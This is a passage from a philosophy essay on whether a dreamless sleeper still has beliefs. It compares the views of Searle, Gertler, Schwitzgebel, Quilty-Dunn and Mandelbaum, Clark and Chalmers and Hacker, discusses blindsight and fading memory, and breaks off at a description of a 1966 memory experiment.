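The connection principle allows that a sleeper has beliefs, but it rules out mental processes that psychologists and linguists posit and nobody can become conscious of. In the Ponzo illusion, two equal bars lie one above the other across two lines that converge towards the top of a picture, and the upper bar looks longer. On a standard explanation, the viewer unconsciously follows two rules: lines converging upwards are going into the distance, and if two things take up the same amount of space on the retina, the more distant one is larger. She therefore infers that the upper bar is farther away, and then that it is larger. Nobody can notice herself doing this, and Searle denied that she does it. He said that the brain makes her see the upper bar as farther away and larger, without any mental steps in between.

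He supported this with a case in which scientists know the mechanism. When you shake your head while looking at a page, your eyes move the opposite way and the print stays steady. This happens because fluid moving in the inner ear sets off nerve signals that pass through the brain stem and cerebellum to your eye muscles, not because you unconsciously follow a rule to move your eyes as far as your head moves, in the opposite direction. Searle compared the rule with the old idea that plants turn their leaves to the sun because they want to survive. Botanists now explain the turning by a hormone, auxin, and add that plants that turn are more likely to survive.

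The reflex is a good example for Searle because the rule seems to add nothing to the account of the wiring. That doesn't show that the Ponzo rules add nothing. Psychologists use the same connection between distance and size to explain how people see ordinary objects, and a description of the nerve cells might not reveal what the illusion and ordinary sight have in common. Searle predicted that a perfect science of the brain would have no place for unconscious inferences, but that is what he and the psychologists disagree about.

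Fodor and Lepore took their example from linguistics. Followers of Noam Chomsky think that English speakers unconsciously accept technical principles of grammar, such as the principle that noun phrases are "bounding nodes". Fodor and Lepore imagined a pill that makes this processing conscious, so that anyone could find out the grammar of English by asking a speaker. The pill would not prove the linguists wrong, because they claim that the processing is unconscious, not that it has to be. They can accept the connection principle if it requires only that a mental state could conceivably become conscious.

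To threaten linguistics, Searle would have to say that each particular unconscious state could itself have been conscious, given the laws of nature. Fodor and Lepore found this implausible. When a word is on the tip of your tongue, you can often guess its first letter and number of syllables. One theory is that the brain's representation of the word is active, but below the threshold of consciousness. Once it crosses that threshold, it has very different effects. If a state's effects help to make it the kind of state it is, the conscious state may be a new one rather than the old one made conscious, just as a particular shout perhaps could not have been a whisper. Fodor and Lepore admitted that this objection was technical, and that they didn't know whether such questions have answers. The objection shows that Searle needed to explain more fully what "could become conscious" means.

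Searle discussed an example that raises the same problem for him. Suppose everyone who wants water has a certain brain configuration. Some people have it and look for water, but because of how their brains are built, they can never become conscious of wanting any. Searle said their desire is still conscious in principle, but blocked. Now suppose other people could feel themselves applying the Ponzo rules, and their brains were then in the same state as ours when we look at the picture. By Searle's reasoning, our use of the rules would also be mental, and merely blocked from consciousness. He needs to limit what counts as a blockage, or his principle will exclude very little.

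### Only what is happening now

Gertler takes a stricter view than Searle, holding that only occurrent states are part of the mind. She starts from Andy Clark and David Chalmers's claim that a man's notebook can contain some of his beliefs if he relies on it as other people rely on memory. She agrees that the notebook and the memory have the same status, but concludes that neither is part of the mind.

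Gertler argued that stored beliefs add nothing to the explanation of what people do. Suppose the woman flies to Lima to visit a government ministry. On Gertler's account, the stored belief gets her on the plane only by producing an occurrent belief that Lima is the capital. If we changed the stored belief but kept her occurrent beliefs the same, she would still catch the flight. One could object that we need the stored belief to explain why she has the occurrent one. Gertler replies that things outside the mind, such as the pavement we walk on, also help to cause what we do. Unlike the pavement, though, the stored belief helps to explain why she thinks of Lima and not Quito.

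Gertler next imagined a woman called Elsa, who has handed control of her thoughts to a demon because she wrongly believes that he is virtuous. The demon gives her whatever occurrent beliefs he likes. He is always there, he works instantly, and she accepts the beliefs without question. Gertler argued that if reliable storage counts as part of the mind because it does the same job as memory, then the demon is part of Elsa's mind. Yet if Elsa read Descartes and began to wonder whether a demon was controlling her, she would surely be wondering about something outside herself.

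These arguments need the premise that anything with the same causal role as a mental state is itself a mental state. Gertler kept the premise and gave up the claim that stored beliefs are mental. Others could reject the premise and keep the claim. They could also deny that the demon has the same role as memory, since he chooses what Elsa will believe, while the woman's memory retrieves what she learned at school.

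In *Privacy and dispositional beliefs*, Gertler defended the more cautious thesis that if there is a deep and principled difference between the mental and everything else, it comes from the special features of occurrent states. One such feature is privacy, which the woman's stored belief has only through the occurrent thought it can produce. Gertler told a reader that she said "occurrent" instead of "conscious" because people use "conscious" in too many ways, and because her claim could be true even if some occurrent states were not conscious.

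Clark and Chalmers had already objected that a view like this would shrink the self to a bundle of passing states and threaten its continuity. Gertler replied by comparing a person's occurrent states to cars made in a factory. The cars belong together because they come from one factory, although the factory is not a car. Similarly, the woman's thoughts on Monday and Tuesday belong together because one lasting organism, including its stored beliefs, produced them. Gertler called this only a sketch. The reply can explain why both days' thoughts are hers, but during her dreamless sleep on Monday night she has no occurrent states, and her friends still say that she knows the capital of Peru.

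### Getting aboutness from experience

Galen Strawson also doubts that dormant states are mental in the full sense. Gertler claimed that her own view was narrower than its rivals, and cited Strawson's 1997 paper on the self as the exception. In *Phenomenal Dispositions*, Henry Ian Schiller lists Strawson among those who deny that non-conscious states have any content. If they have none, nothing in the sleeping woman is about Lima, so she has no belief about it in the sense that interests most philosophers.

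Strawson is one of a group of philosophers who try to explain all intentionality, or aboutness, through phenomenal consciousness. They say that what it is like to have a thought or perception determines what it is about, and that anything else that is about something gets its aboutness from experience. Schiller, borrowing a name from Uriah Kriegel, calls this the phenomenal intentionality research programme. Its defenders point out that it seems impossible to have a bluish visual experience without representing blueness. They also say that a brain in a vat with no interesting causal connection to the things around it would still have a view of how things are, as long as it had experiences. These examples suggest that experience is enough for aboutness, but they don't show that all aboutness comes from experience, and a dormant belief looks like a counterexample.

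Schiller sorts the available responses into three. Some philosophers join Strawson in denying that dormant states have content. Others say that dormant states have experiences of their own, which is hard to believe of someone in a dreamless sleep. Most, including Searle, say that a dormant belief is a disposition to have the right kind of conscious thought. It can't be a disposition to have just any thought with the right content. A man who likes to imagine flying out of his office on a dragon is disposed to think about doing so, but he doesn't believe that he will. He would have to be disposed to *judge* that he will, which means thinking it with conviction. So the proposal implies that

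if S believes that p, then, if S were to consider whether p, S would judge that p.

Schiller thinks a mental state need not be conscious or able to become conscious. Suppose a man called Tom finishes his usual ride on an exercise bike and sets off across campus to his office, leaving his keys in the bike's cupholder. He is walking there on purpose and knows that he can't get in without his keys, so Schiller says that he believes they are in his pocket. But if Tom thought about it, he would judge that they weren't. A defender of the proposal could reply that Tom has no belief about his pocket and is simply following his routine. Either way, the sleeping woman is an easier case, because what she would do and what she would judge agree.

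In *Beliefs as Self-Verifying Fictions*, Angela Mendelovici offers another way to give dormant beliefs content. Schiller groups her earlier work with Strawson's, but here she accepts that people have standing beliefs. She begins with a reason to doubt that they do. A belief is there whenever we ask ourselves what we think, just as a refrigerator light is on whenever we open the door, so we can't tell by introspection whether the belief was there before we asked.

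Mendelovici answers that we give ourselves our beliefs. If you say "Let the salt shaker stand for the getaway car", the salt shaker represents the car for you and for anyone who goes along with it. She argues that all representation beyond what we experience works like this. The woman is disposed to accept the thought that Lima is the capital as her own whenever it comes to mind, and this disposition counts as ascribing the content to herself. She doesn't have to be doing anything at the time, just as a stop sign means "stop" when nobody is thinking about it. In this sense the belief is a fiction, but ascribing it to herself makes it true that she has it.

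The theory explains why a belief seems to belong to the person who has it, and it avoids the claim that sleepers have hidden experiences. But it may count too many thoughts as beliefs. The woman would accept at once that Lima has more than nine bakeries, although she has never had the thought. If being disposed to accept a thought as her own is enough for belief, it is not clear why she doesn't already believe this one. The theory also has trouble with beliefs that people disown. A manager may sincerely say that all applicants are equal and still keep overlooking those from one group. Mendelovici says that the manager may have a "trait-belief", a set of dispositions that need not represent anything. She allows that insects and artificial intelligences could have trait-beliefs even if they lack consciousness and so could not have genuine beliefs.

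### Is causal role enough?

A functionalist will ask what genuine beliefs do that trait-beliefs and inner causal states do not. If the woman's stored state has the causal role of a belief, functionalists count it as one, regardless of whether she is conscious of it or what she ascribes to herself. They don't need to explain how a dormant belief could involve experience, because they don't think experience is what makes a state a belief.

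Mendelovici denies that such states are about anything in the sense that interests her, but she doesn't deny that people have them or that they explain behaviour. She introduces this sense by pointing to a feature we notice in our own conscious thoughts and perceptions. She says an unconscious state could turn out to have that feature too, so her case depends on her further claim that only experience and ascription can make something represent. The functionalist has the stronger argument if we want beliefs to explain what people do, but Mendelovici's view is more attractive if we want them to explain how the world seems to a person and what that person can be held to.

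Functionalists still have to explain how a causal role makes a state about Lima, and not everyone who rejects the connection principle thinks it does. Fodor and Lepore say that causal role makes a state a belief rather than a desire or a doubt, but they do not think it determines what the belief is about. Functionalists who say that only causal role matters must also either count Gertler's demon as part of Elsa's mind or find a difference between his causal role and memory's.

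Tim Crane thinks the unconscious mind is real but is not a list of separate propositions. Part of his reasoning, as Schiller reports it, is that a conscious thought unfolds over time while a dormant state simply persists, so the two must have different kinds of content. He therefore uses "judgement" for the conscious event and "belief" for the lasting state. The sleeping woman shows why this view might be attractive. She knows that Lima is the capital of Peru, that Peru's capital is not Bogotá, and that a letter to the Peruvian president should probably go to Lima. Any count of her beliefs here seems arbitrary. Perhaps she has one complicated understanding of Peru, from which she makes different judgements when asked different questions.

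That would weaken Searle's argument. He asked how the nerve cells of a sleeping person could have the exact aspect of a conscious thought. On Crane's picture they may not need to, because the woman could form the thought in a definite way when someone asks her. Still, her understanding must have enough structure to explain why she says "Lima" every time, and calling it one complicated state doesn't describe that structure.

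### Blindsight

Blindsight is the best-known experimental case of what looks like an active unconscious state. It occurs in people who have lost some or all of the primary visual cortex, the part of the brain's surface that first receives most signals from the eyes. Ian Phillips describes the most studied patient, GY, in *Blindsight Is Qualitatively Degraded Conscious Vision* (2021). A traffic accident at age eight led to the loss of nearly all of this area in the left half of GY's brain. He says that he lost all his vision to the right and used to walk into lamp-posts. When experimenters flashed a bright spot that looked about as big as a thumbnail at arm's length, he consistently reported seeing nothing across most of his blind side.

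Researchers get a different result when they make the patient choose. In one experiment, a black circle flashed during one of two short intervals, and GY had to say which. He did well even when he reported no awareness of the circle. When he had to say which way something was moving, he was right almost every time in some conditions. Another patient, DB, said he saw nothing on his left but could distinguish Xs from Os there. Most researchers have concluded that these patients can use visual information without being conscious of it.

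Phillips argues that people with blindsight have weak and abnormal conscious vision, and that they are reluctant to call it seeing. His argument uses signal detection theory, in which each stimulus produces a sensory response of some strength, and random noise produces responses too. d′ is the distance between the average response to a stimulus and the average response to noise alone, measured in standard deviations. A person asked "Did you see anything?" says yes only if the response passes a threshold, called the criterion, and a cautious person sets it high.

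Suppose d′ is 1.5 and the person's criterion is 3.5 standard deviations above the average for noise. He will say yes to only about 2% of the flashes. If he has to choose between two intervals, however, he can pick the one with the stronger response and ignore the criterion. His chance of being right is

P(correct) = Φ(d′/√2) ≈ 0.86

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The same person, with the same eyesight, would deny seeing almost every flash and still choose the right interval 86% of the time.

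Phillips and Block discussed this "problem of the criterion" in a 2016 debate. Researchers can't assume that someone who denies seeing a stimulus but responds to it correctly has perceived it unconsciously. However, the calculation does not prove that the perception was conscious. The response in the theory is only a quantity, and the same calculation would apply to a smoke alarm with its sensitivity turned down. Phillips therefore also relies on what the patients say about their experience and how they behave across many tasks. He accepts that he must explain why they are so cautious about the blind side and why their caution is unstable when the stimulus is not moving.

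Other researchers had raised similar doubts. Overgaard, Fehl and colleagues (2008) asked whether a patient known as GR had unconscious vision or severely degraded conscious vision, and argued that the usual measures of awareness may miss some of it. The review *Visual experience and blindsight* notes that the literature contains many often contradictory remarks about patients' remaining visual experience.

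Matthias Michel and Hakwan Lau, in *Is Blindsight Possible Under Signal Detection Theory?*, replied that Phillips's view offers alternative explanations for some of the studies, but they did not accept that it explains blindsight away. A patient's vision may also be partly conscious and partly unconscious. For example, a patient might have a faint experience of a moving spot and still judge its direction better than that experience would allow. Phillips has shown that simple denials of seeing are poor evidence of unconscious vision, but that is not enough to show that there is none.

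Unconscious vision in blindsight, if it exists, would not refute Searle. He compared the people who can't become conscious of wanting water to patients with blindsight, and said that both have states that could in principle be conscious but are blocked. Gertler could also accept unconscious vision, because a state that is guiding GY's answer may be occurrent without being conscious. Unconscious vision would count against the claim that every mental state must actually be conscious, if we agreed that the visual state was mental. But we could agree that it was mental and still deny that a belief is mental when it isn't guiding anything.

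If Phillips is right, philosophers who tie the mind to experience face one fewer counterexample. They could not explain away the belief about Lima in the same way, because a woman in a dreamless sleep has no faint experience of Lima that she is too cautious to report.

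## What separates a belief already held from one that would be formed if asked?

A person who can count will agree, if asked, that 13 is more than 12, that 14 is more than 12, and so on. If she already believes all these things, she has infinitely many beliefs about the number 12, and no finite brain could store a separate record of each. So either most of these beliefs have no record of their own, or she doesn't have them until someone asks.

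Everyday facts multiply in the same way. In *Representational Realism and the Problem of Tacit Belief* (2025), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel imagines a woman, Cynthia, who knows there is beer in her fridge. She would agree that there are at least three bottles of Lucky Lager in the fridge door, at least three cheap beers in the kitchen and about four bottled beers in the usual place. If such claims can vary in nine respects, such as brand, price and location, with ten options for each, there are a billion of them. Even if Cynthia stored only 1% of these, she would have ten million records about the beer.

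### Retrieving an answer or working it out

In 1994 Robert Audi distinguished dispositional beliefs, such as the sleeping woman's belief about Lima, from dispositions to believe, such as her readiness to agree that the city has more than nine bakeries. She says yes when asked about either, so the two look alike from the outside.

Some cases are easy to sort, such as Schwitzgebel's example of the claim that 112 is not divisible by 3. A number is divisible by 3 only if the sum of its digits is, and 1 + 1 + 2 = 4. People who know this rule can work out the answer, so they have a disposition to believe the claim, but it would be odd to say that they believed it before doing the sum.

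It can be hard to tell whether a belief was already held. *Against dispositionalism* (Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum 2017) quotes Daniel Dennett's remark that zebras in the wild do not wear overcoats, which had probably never occurred to his audience. If a belief has to begin at some time, this one seems to begin when we hear the remark. Yet a tourist who saw a zebra in an overcoat would be astonished at once, without first asking herself what zebras wear. This suggests she already believed that they don't wear overcoats. Alternatively, she may only have had an idea of what zebras look like, which this animal didn't fit.

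Audi's distinction is also hard to apply to beliefs about numbers. Most of us learned that 13 comes after 12 by reciting the numbers in order. We have probably never considered whether 4,871 is more than 4,870, so we must apply a rule, but we answer almost as fast and don't notice ourselves applying it. To use the distinction, we would need to know whether a person retrieved her answer or formed it, and she can't tell by introspection. Schwitzgebel accepts the distinction but thinks its border is fuzzy.

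### A stored core and easy inferences

The counting problem is most pressing for representationalists, who hold that to believe something is to have an inner representation of it that plays the right causal role. Hartry Field in 1978 and William Lycan in 1986 were among the representationalists who discussed it. The solution that came out of this work is that a person stores a small number of *core* beliefs, and that her other beliefs are *tacit*, meaning that she could quickly derive them from the core. Suppose Cynthia has stored the information that there are four bottles of Lucky Lager in the fridge door. She also knows that Lucky Lager is a cheap beer and that the door is part of the fridge. She can then easily infer that there is cheap beer in the fridge, that there are fewer than five bottles of Lucky Lager in the door, that there are fewer than six, and so on. In general,

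S believes that p if and only if S has stored representations from which p is swiftly derivable.

Tacit beliefs differ from Audi's dispositions to believe in that Cynthia is supposed to have her tacit beliefs already. But the definition separates the two only by the word "swiftly", which doesn't do so reliably. Anyone who knows the rule can swiftly derive the answer about 112, so by this definition she believed it all along.

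If a person already believes whatever she can derive quickly enough from a core set of beliefs, we could try to set a limit on the derivation. If the limit is one second, a woman who is quick at sums has more beliefs about numbers than her sister who knows the same rules, and she loses some of them when she is tired. If the limit is a number of steps, what she believes depends on which shortcuts she has learned. We also can't say that whatever follows from a belief by one easy step is itself a belief, because we could repeat the step from each new belief. The woman would then believe every theorem that has a proof made of easy steps, including theorems that took mathematicians centuries to prove. The steps have to start from the core each time, so we need to know what is in the core.

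A further problem arises when a person has stored both *p* and *not-p* without noticing. From *p* she can infer "*p* or *q*", where *q* is any claim at all, and from that and *not-p* she can infer *q*. If a short logical derivation were enough for tacit belief, she would believe everything. The obvious reply is that nobody reasons like this, and that "swiftly derivable" should mean what a person would in fact infer. But then what she tacitly believes depends on how she is disposed to think, so a theory that began with stored contents now relies on dispositions for most of our beliefs.

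Schwitzgebel also objects that we have no way to tell which beliefs are core. Cynthia may have stored "There's beer in the fridge" and be able to derive the claim about Lucky Lager using other things she knows, or the reverse, or she may have stored both or neither. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think experiments could settle such questions, because inference usually takes longer than retrieval. Someone who has stored that there are eight planets, but not that there are fewer than 127, should agree with the first claim more quickly. They admit that speed alone is not decisive, because retrieving an old password may take longer than working out whether the universe contains more atoms than there have been presidents called Bush.

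Schwitzgebel doubts that experimenters could separate such differences from the time needed to understand the sentences. They could make some progress by teaching one group a fact directly, teaching another group facts that imply it, and asking both groups the same question. The results would be evidence about newly learned facts, but they would not reveal what Cynthia has stored about her fridge.

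Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum don't need to define "swiftly", because they say that a person literally believes only what she has stored. They concede that any version of representationalism that respects the evidence "makes a hash of our intuitions about belief ascription". This is a large concession, because if Cynthia has stored only a fact about Lucky Lager, she may not yet believe that there is beer in the fridge when she gets up to fetch one.

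### Dispositions instead of a store

Dispositionalists hold that to believe something is to be disposed to act, reason and feel in the ways typical of that belief, so they don't have to say what the woman has stored. Ryle's example was a skater who believes the ice is dangerously thin. He will say so and draw conclusions from it, but he is also "prone to skate warily, to shudder, to dwell in imagination on possible disasters".

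The usual objection to older versions of this view is that a belief does not lead to any particular behaviour by itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces this objection to Roderick Chisholm. A man who believes it will rain takes an umbrella only if he also believes that umbrellas keep rain off and wants to stay dry. A definition of belief in terms of behaviour therefore has to mention other beliefs and desires.

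Schwitzgebel (2000), in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, avoids this objection by not trying to define belief in non-mental terms. He says each belief has a *dispositional stereotype*, a cluster of dispositions that we associate with it. In the woman's case, the stereotype includes behavioural dispositions, such as saying "Lima" when asked for Peru's capital; cognitive dispositions, such as concluding that an embassy in the capital is in Lima; and phenomenal dispositions, which are dispositions to have certain experiences, such as surprise on reading that the capital is Cusco. She believes that Lima is the capital if she matches the stereotype closely enough and in the right respects, but no single disposition is necessary or sufficient. Schwitzgebel compares this with being hot-tempered, which is also a matter of fitting a pattern. Moore and Botterill (2023), in *Why beliefs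 are not dispositional stereotypes*, describe his account as the old dispositionalism with a few tweaks.

The woman shows none of these dispositions while asleep, but Schwitzgebel allows for excusing conditions. If a man believes there is beer in his fridge and blacks out, we don't count his failure to offer a guest a beer as evidence that he lacks the belief. Dreamless sleep should excuse the woman in the same way. Schwitzgebel offers no rule for telling good excuses from bad ones, and doubts that there is one. He thinks we judge by how far the failure extends to other situations. A woman who fails to answer because she is asleep will probably answer tomorrow, but one who is awake, understands the question and sincerely answers "Cusco" will probably go wrong in other situations too.

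Dispositionalism makes the problem of counting beliefs much less worrying. We can describe one pattern of dispositions both as believing that there is beer in the fridge and as believing that there are fewer than 100 bottles in it, just as we can describe a skirt's one length both as reaching the knee and as shorter than ankle length.

The view also distinguishes beliefs a person already holds from those she would form if asked, though only by degree. Suppose a colleague proposes to divide 112 chairs equally among three rooms. The woman would not object until she had done the sum, so the fact that 112 isn't divisible by three doesn't yet affect what she expects. But if the colleague said that Lima had only four bakeries, she would be surprised immediately. By Schwitzgebel's standard, she comes close to already believing that Lima has more than nine, even though she has never thought about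 it. Philosophers who would call this a mere disposition to believe are probably giving too much weight to whether she has had the thought before.

### What explains the dispositions?

Representationalists object that dispositionalists describe a pattern without explaining it. The woman says "Lima", flies to Lima and is surprised to read "Cusco", and it would be a strange coincidence if nothing inside her connected these. Jerry Fodor explained this by saying that she has a sentence about Lima in her language of thought. She can rearrange the parts of such a sentence, which would explain why anyone who can think that Pizarro captured Atahualpa can also think that Atahualpa captured Pizarro. Other representationalists prefer something like an inner map. Moving a mountain on a map changes its distance from everything else at once, and people often seem to update their beliefs in this effortless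 way.

Philosophers often say a belief is a sentence in the "belief box". Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum take this metaphor to mean only that a person can believe, doubt or hope the same thing by standing in different relations to the same representation. They think the phrase has misled critics into imagining a single place where the mind keeps its beliefs. In their view, people store beliefs in several separate fragments, which may contradict one another.

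One argument against dispositionalism uses an old experiment on sorting cards. People asked to pick out the spades and clubs are faster and make fewer mistakes than people asked to pick out the cards that are neither diamonds nor hearts, even though both instructions select the same cards. If the sorters represent their task in something like a sentence, those given the second instruction have extra negations to process, which would explain why they are slower. A dispositionalist can say that these sorters are disposed to be slower, but that doesn't explain why they have that disposition.

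Another argument concerns how beliefs change. In an experiment published in 1959, Festinger and Carlsmith had people turn knobs pointlessly, then paid them either $1 or $20 to tell the next participants that the task was fun. Those paid $1 later reported liking the task more. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum explain that a person who believes she is good, and also believes she lied for almost nothing, feels uncomfortable and relieves the discomfort by coming to believe the task was fun. They think psychologists discover what beliefs are by finding laws like this about how people acquire, store and change them.

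These experiments give us reason to think that people have representations that affect what they do, but they don't show that believing consists in having one. Schwitzgebel makes this reply in *The Nature of Belief From a Philosophical Perspective* (2022). Extraverts presumably have something in their brains that makes them outgoing, but we don't define extraversion as having an inner switch set to "E". He allows that a matching representation may be present whenever someone believes something, and objects only to defining belief as having one. In a blog post, *dispositionalism vs representationalism* (2016), he had gone further, writing that he would abandon dispositionalism if scientists ever found the structure that a person has when she believes that her daughter is at school.

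His later position is easier to defend. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an imaginary alien called Rudolfo who settles in the United States and becomes a tax lawyer and football fan. Most people would say that he believes a field goal is worth three points, even if they knew nothing about what was inside him. A discovery about human brains would not oblige them to withdraw that claim. Representationalists can answer that we would say this only because we assume that something suitable is inside him.

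### A memory that fades over decades

Believing may also be a matter of degree because memories fade. Schwitzgebel's *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!* (2023) lists gradual change among the main problems for representationalism. Ludwig's *Dispositionalism, Yay!* recounts Schwitzgebel's example of a student who learns that the ancient Chinese philosopher Mengzi debated a man called Gaozi in passage 6A1 of the *Mengzi*. Over the following decades, the student gradually loses the name, the location and the topic of the debate, and he needs increasingly favourable conditions to recall any of it.

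Schwitzgebel describes a similar loss of his own. In college he could easily recall the surname of his roommate's best friend. Later he could only have picked it out from a list of similar names, then only less reliably, and eventually he forgot it entirely. He thinks the belief didn't end at any particular moment. For a long time he was in between, since he would have acted in some ways, but not others, like someone who believed the name was, say, Guericke.

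A representationalist can say that the student keeps the representation and only gets worse at retrieving it. Schwitzgebel answers that if people ever lose representations, the student must lose this one at some moment, and it is hard to say when. He also finds it hard to accept that a remaining trace is enough for a man to believe that Mengzi debated Gaozi, when the man sincerely says he has no idea whom Mengzi debated and can almost never recall the name.

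Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum reply to the general form of the case by separating storage from access. A representation can stay stored while gradually becoming easier or harder to reach, open to more or fewer mental systems, and retrievable under more or fewer conditions. They say the case seems to have no answer only because the description leaves out the details, which tests of recall and recognition could supply. They treat a briefer lapse the same way. In Schwitzgebel's example, a man called Ben reads in an email that a bridge on his route will be closed, but drives towards it the next morning anyway. On their account, Ben has stored the fact but fails to access it in time.

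This works well for Ben, who smacks his forehead when he sees the bridge, but it is less convincing for the student in old age. Tests could show that he still has a trace, for example if he relearned the name faster than people who had never known it, but not that having the trace amounts to believing. Representationalists can reply to Schwitzgebel's demand for a moment of loss that a representation might decay gradually, as ink can fade until a word is half legible. This reply lets them accept in-between cases too, but they must give up the idea that a representation is normally either present or absent.

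The fading memory also shows why it is hard to separate retrieving a belief from forming one. At forty, the student may answer "Gaozi" unprompted. At sixty, he may need to hear that the name begins with G, and at seventy, he may need to see it on a short list. At eighty, the examiner may have to tell him the answer, and he will believe it because she said so. That final belief is new, but his need for help grows gradually, and no particular amount of help marks the point where he stops retrieving the old belief and starts forming a new one.

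### Otto's notebook

In 1998 Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued that some of a person's dormant beliefs can be outside the person's head. In their example, Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, recalls that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes what he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He hears about the same exhibition, looks up the museum's address in his notebook and walks there too. Most people would agree that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street before she recalled it. Clark and Chalmers argued that Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook.

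They pointed to four features of his case:

- The notebook is a constant in Otto's life, and he rarely acts without consulting it when it would be relevant.
- He can get at the information without difficulty.
- He accepts it automatically when he reads it.
- He consciously accepted it at some time in the past, and it is in the notebook for that reason.

Clark and Chalmers were unsure whether belief really requires past acceptance, since a person might pick up beliefs without noticing.

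They argue that if something outside the head does a job that we would count as part of someone's thinking if it happened inside the head, we should count it too. We explain Inga's walk by her wish to see the exhibition and her belief about the address. The entry in Otto's notebook helps explain his walk in the same way, so by this reasoning we should call it a belief too. Gertler used the same principle to argue that neither the entry nor Inga's stored memory is part of the mind.

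Many people first object that Otto believes only that the address is in his notebook, and comes to believe that the museum is on 53rd Street when he reads it. Clark and Chalmers answered that this adds a needless step. We could equally say that Inga believes only that the address is in her memory, but nobody explains her walk that way. They are right that Otto need not think about the notebook as he reaches for it. But he does have beliefs about the notebook, and he would go looking for it if he left it on a bus.

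Critics can also compare the notebook to the closed atlas, which is about Peru only because people read it that way. A defender can say that the belief belongs to the system of Otto and the notebook together, which includes its own reader. But Otto still has to read the notebook, and it is not obvious that Inga's brain has to read anything.

A more serious difference is that memories come to mind without our looking for them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a man called Kai who has learned that Pluto is no longer a planet. When he reads in an old textbook days later that there are nine planets, he involuntarily remembers what he learned. Otto has his notebook in his pocket, but he consults it only if he notices that it is relevant. If a friend says that the museum is on 51st Street, Inga will be surprised, but Otto won't be unless it occurs to him to check. If he hears that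 police have closed 53rd Street, he won't realise that he may have trouble getting to the museum.

Otto therefore has only part of the stereotype for believing that the museum is on 53rd Street. He will give the right address and go to the right place, but he lacks the surprise and many of the unprompted inferences. On Schwitzgebel's account, he is in between believing this and not believing it. He does worse by Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's standards, because nothing in a closed notebook responds to conflicting information as stored beliefs do in psychologists' experiments. These shortcomings don't depend on the notebook being outside his body. An implant in Inga's brain that worked only when she decided to consult it would have the same ones, and a device that interrupted Otto with the right page at the right time would have fewer.

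Without the requirement of past acceptance, the counting problem returns. A man who always carries a phone and trusts it may already have a belief about the population of every town in Peru, because he could look it up in seconds. Keeping the requirement excludes beliefs about towns he has never looked up, but it also excludes anything Inga absorbed without noticing. Clark and Chalmers need a limit of this kind, just as Field and Lycan needed a limit on easy inference.

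Sleep makes the notebook theory look stranger but does not refute it. On this theory, if a burglar takes Otto's notebook from his bedside table while he sleeps, Otto loses thousands of beliefs without any change in his body. A defender can compare the theft to a stroke that destroys some of Inga's memories overnight. The comparison is fair if the notebook does what memory does, but judging by the closed street example, it does only part of that.

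### Neither a mental state nor a disposition

The Oxford philosopher P. M. S. Hacker argues in *Of the Ontology of Belief* that believing something is not a feeling, a mental state or a disposition to do or feel anything. Most of the other writers assume otherwise.

Hacker gives ten reasons for denying that belief is a mental state, and one of them is about sleep. By mental states he means states of consciousness, such as being cheerful, anxious or deep in concentration. They end when we fall asleep, and a visitor can interrupt them. But a man who has believed something for twenty years has not stopped believing it every night. Hacker therefore accepts that a woman who believes that Lima is the capital of Peru still believes it while she sleeps, and this is one of his reasons for denying that her belief is a mental state. Searle, by contrast, took it for granted that a sleeper's belief is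 mental.

Some of Hacker's other reasons concern grammar. We say that a woman is in a cheerful state, but not that she is in a state of believing that Lima is the capital. She can be tired of being anxious but not tired of believing something. Hacker also argues that a person can be in only a few states of mind at once but holds countless beliefs. Someone who believes that a book is red also believes that it is not green and not blue, and Hacker sees no clear way to say whether these are one belief or several. Finally, someone who believes something is either right or wrong about it, but nobody is right or wrong simply by being cheerful.

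*Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* (Schwitzgebel, 2008) uses similar facts about language to support a different conclusion. We say that a man is guessing that New York may not exist in 200 years, but not that he "is believing" it, and he does not stop believing it when he thinks about something else. Schwitzgebel infers that there are passing judgements but no passing beliefs, and he still counts the lasting belief as a set of dispositions.

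Hacker shows convincingly that beliefs are not like moods. But functionalists who call a belief a mental state mean that it has a certain causal role, not that it is like a mood, and the absence of the phrase "in a state of believing" from ordinary English does not show that nothing has that role. His remark about being right or wrong is a stronger objection. A stored pattern in the brain is not obviously correct or incorrect, and anyone who identifies it with the belief has to explain what makes it one or the other. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum would say that the pattern is a representation, and that representations can misrepresent. The question then becomes how a pattern in the brain comes to represent Lima.

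Hacker offers a kind of positive test. Someone who believes something accepts it as a reason for thinking, feeling or acting in a certain way when the occasion arises. The sleeper passes because she would treat the fact about Lima as a reason once awake. It is less clear whether Otto passes, since he can't treat the address as a reason until he has read it.

The views divide over the three cases as follows. Some of the verdicts are consequences that their defenders did not draw themselves.

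| View | The sleeper and Lima | The student and Mengzi | Otto before he looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audi's distinction | Believes it | Believes it for as long as he can retrieve it and not merely relearn it | Depends on whether reading the entry counts as retrieving or forming a belief |
| Stored core and easy inference (Field, Lycan) | Believes it | Believes it until he loses the representation | Believes it only if a notebook entry counts as a stored representation |
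| Storage in the mind (Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum) | Believes it | Believes it while the representation survives, however hard it is to reach | Probably does not believe it |
| Dispositionalism (Ryle, Schwitzgebel) | Believes it, since sleep is an excuse | In between for many years | In between |
| Extended mind (Clark and Chalmers) | Believes it | Less and less clearly believes it as retrieval gets harder | Believes it |
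| Neither state nor disposition (Hacker) | Believes it, but this is not a mental state | No clear verdict | No clear verdict |

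## What happens in the brain while a memory is not being used?

The old student who can no longer say whom Mengzi debated may still have a trace of the name in his brain. In the 1960s, psychologists found a way to detect such traces, which would be impossible if William James was right that recall is the only proof of retention. They had people learn the same material but tested them in different ways.

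### Available but not accessible

In *Availability Versus Accessibility of Information in Memory for Words*, Tulving and Pearlstone (1966) played tape-recorded lists to 929 high-school students in the Toronto area. The lists gave category names, each followed by one, two or four words from that category, such as "weapons" followed by "bomb" and "cannon". The students knew they had to remember only the words, not the category names. Immediately afterwards, half of each class wrote the words they could recall on blank lines, and the other half did the same with the category names printed in front of them.

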